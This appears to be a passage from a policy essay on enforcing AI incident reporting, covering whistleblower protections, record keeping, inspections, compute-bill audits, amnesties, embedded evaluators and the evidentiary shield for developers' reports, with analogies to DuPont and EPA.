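Whistleblowers are most useful against concealment, because they can reveal a result that the company has left out of every filing. SB 53 protects California employees who assess or manage risk when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They must reasonably believe that their employer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law.

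A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. A separate California law protects all employees who report legal violations. The EU's whistleblowing directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, and the AI Office has an online form for them.

California's whistleblower protections are weakest in the same cases as its reporting rules. Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model can help make a pathogen, and her managers keep the result quiet. SB 53 doesn't generally treat that result as an incident, so she can't simply say that the company failed to report one. She would have to show reasonable grounds for believing there was a specific and substantial danger, and she might not know whether the law protected her until a court decided.

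Employees who have a legal right to speak may also stay silent. Several DuPont employees and lawyers handled the blood and water results, yet EPA learned of the results from an opposing lawyer. An AI law could adopt the written notice that EPA's guidance requires when a company decides not to report an employee's finding. If the developer also had to record its reasons and keep the tester's reply, an inspector could later read both.

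### Records, inspections and computing bills

The DuPont case depended on a 1981 blood record that the company had kept for 19 years. Under the EU Code, AI developers must keep incident records for at least five years. A similar rule would have let DuPont destroy the blood record in 1986. A developer should keep test results for as long as anyone can use the model, and for some years afterwards.

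Developers could also send the regulator a weekly digital fingerprint of their test log, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone changed or deleted an entry. The regulator would learn nothing about the tests until it inspected the log, and could then use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered the file. The fingerprint would not reveal tests that the developer never logged.

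The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the commerce secretary inspect records, summon witnesses and order a company to produce missing documents. How much an inspection would find depends on what the company has hidden. Suppose a developer logs 1,000 test results a year, fails to report 20 that it should have reported, and an inspector checks 50 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the 20 is

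1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

If the developer withheld only one result, the chance falls to 5 percent. Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread carelessness but poor at finding a single withheld result. To find one, inspectors would do better to read the minutes of safety meetings and any memos explaining why a result was not reportable. DuPont's letter to General Electric was such a document.

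Records from companies that rent out computing power can also help detect unreported training runs. The 90-day run of 9 × 10^25 operations described earlier would need about 29,000 chips if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A customer renting that many chips for three months is easy to spot in a provider's bills, which a regulator could compare with the training-run notices it had received.

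The comparison would miss developers that own their data centers, unless they also had to report their own computing use. It would also show only that a run had taken place. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it, so the bills would be of little help in detecting a withheld test result. Outside evaluators' records would be more useful for that, because evaluators know which tests they ran and what they told the developer, just as a contract laboratory knows about Pellworth's rat study.

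### Amnesty for late reports

The 1991 program shows that a modest, predictable penalty can bring in a lot of information quickly. But its $1 million cap favored the worst offenders. For a company with 500 late animal studies, the cap would have cut the penalty from $3 million to $1 million, or $2,000 per study. A steep discount can also lead companies to delay reporting until the next one is offered.

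The program also made later enforcement harder. EPA postponed the part on environmental contamination until it had written new guidance, and spent years issuing amendments and waivers. DuPont later argued that the amendments and waivers covered its failure to report the drinking-water results. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and EPA agreed to count penalties for that violation only up to 1996.

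An amnesty for unreported AI findings would be more useful two or three years after a reporting law took effect, once the regulator and developers had discovered where they read the law differently. On the first day, developers would have no missed reports to confess. The regulator should first publish examples of reportable findings, then accept late reports for perhaps six months, with a fixed end date. The amnesty could exclude any finding that the developer had deliberately hidden or that had already led to serious harm.

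### Assessors inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members from the nonprofit evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

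OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Assessors with this much access could catch things that a written report would not reveal. They might see a worrying result before managers had agreed on an explanation, or notice that a team had dropped a planned test. That makes them useful against narrow readings of the reporting rules and delayed reports, which are hard to prove afterwards. But a developer could leave its most sensitive project outside the agreed scope.

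Comparing METR to a bank examiner overstates its power. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change, while METR's main power is to publish. If a developer redacts an important sentence or delays the report until after a launch, the public may learn of a problem too late. Developers also take part voluntarily, so an assessor that wants to keep its access has some reason to avoid a serious dispute.

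A law could fix part of this by giving the regulator the unredacted report on the day the assessor finishes it, with a record of each redaction and delay the developer requested. The developer should also have to tell the regulator if it ends an assessor's access early. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would already have to refer imminent catastrophic risks to the government, and Congress could require the same of assessors working under private agreements.

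### Shielding a company from its own report

The AI Incident Reporting Act encourages reporting partly by limiting how reports can be used against developers. Under the House of Representatives text, nobody could use a developer's report, or material the developer created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

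The bill has three exceptions. The government could use a report to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety, or to check whether the developer had followed the reporting law. The developer would also remain liable for the underlying incident if someone could prove the case with information obtained independently.

The case for the shield is that it lowers the cost of reporting honestly. Suppose reporting a finding would cost a developer $50 million in delayed sales and $20 million in extra legal liability. Withholding it would save $70 million, and the bill's penalty in the earlier example would deter withholding only if the savings were below $54 million. If the shield removed the $20 million in liability, withholding would save only $50 million, so the penalty would be enough to make reporting the cheaper choice. Engineers could also describe mistakes frankly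 in the report, without lawyers softening the wording.

The shield could also protect a careless company. Suppose a thief steals a model's weights because the developer let 200 employees share one password, and the developer reports the theft within seven days. If a state attorney general learns of the theft from the report and then demands the password records, the developer might argue that the records aren't independent evidence because the report prompted the search. The bill doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed. Victims could still seek the company's ordinary records in a lawsuit, because the protection for material created solely for the report wouldn't cover them.

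The ban on using reports "to regulate" a developer is harder to defend. EPA can use a substantial risk notice from Pellworth to justify restricting the hardener. The AI bill's safety exception would probably allow an emergency response to a dangerous model, but a developer could challenge a lasting restriction based on its own report.

Congress could narrow the shield so that it only barred fines for mistakes that developers reported promptly and completely, with an exception for reckless or deliberate conduct. The government could still use the reports to restrict the model, write rules and look for other evidence. Developers would still fear restrictions on their products, so some would be less candid than under the full shield.
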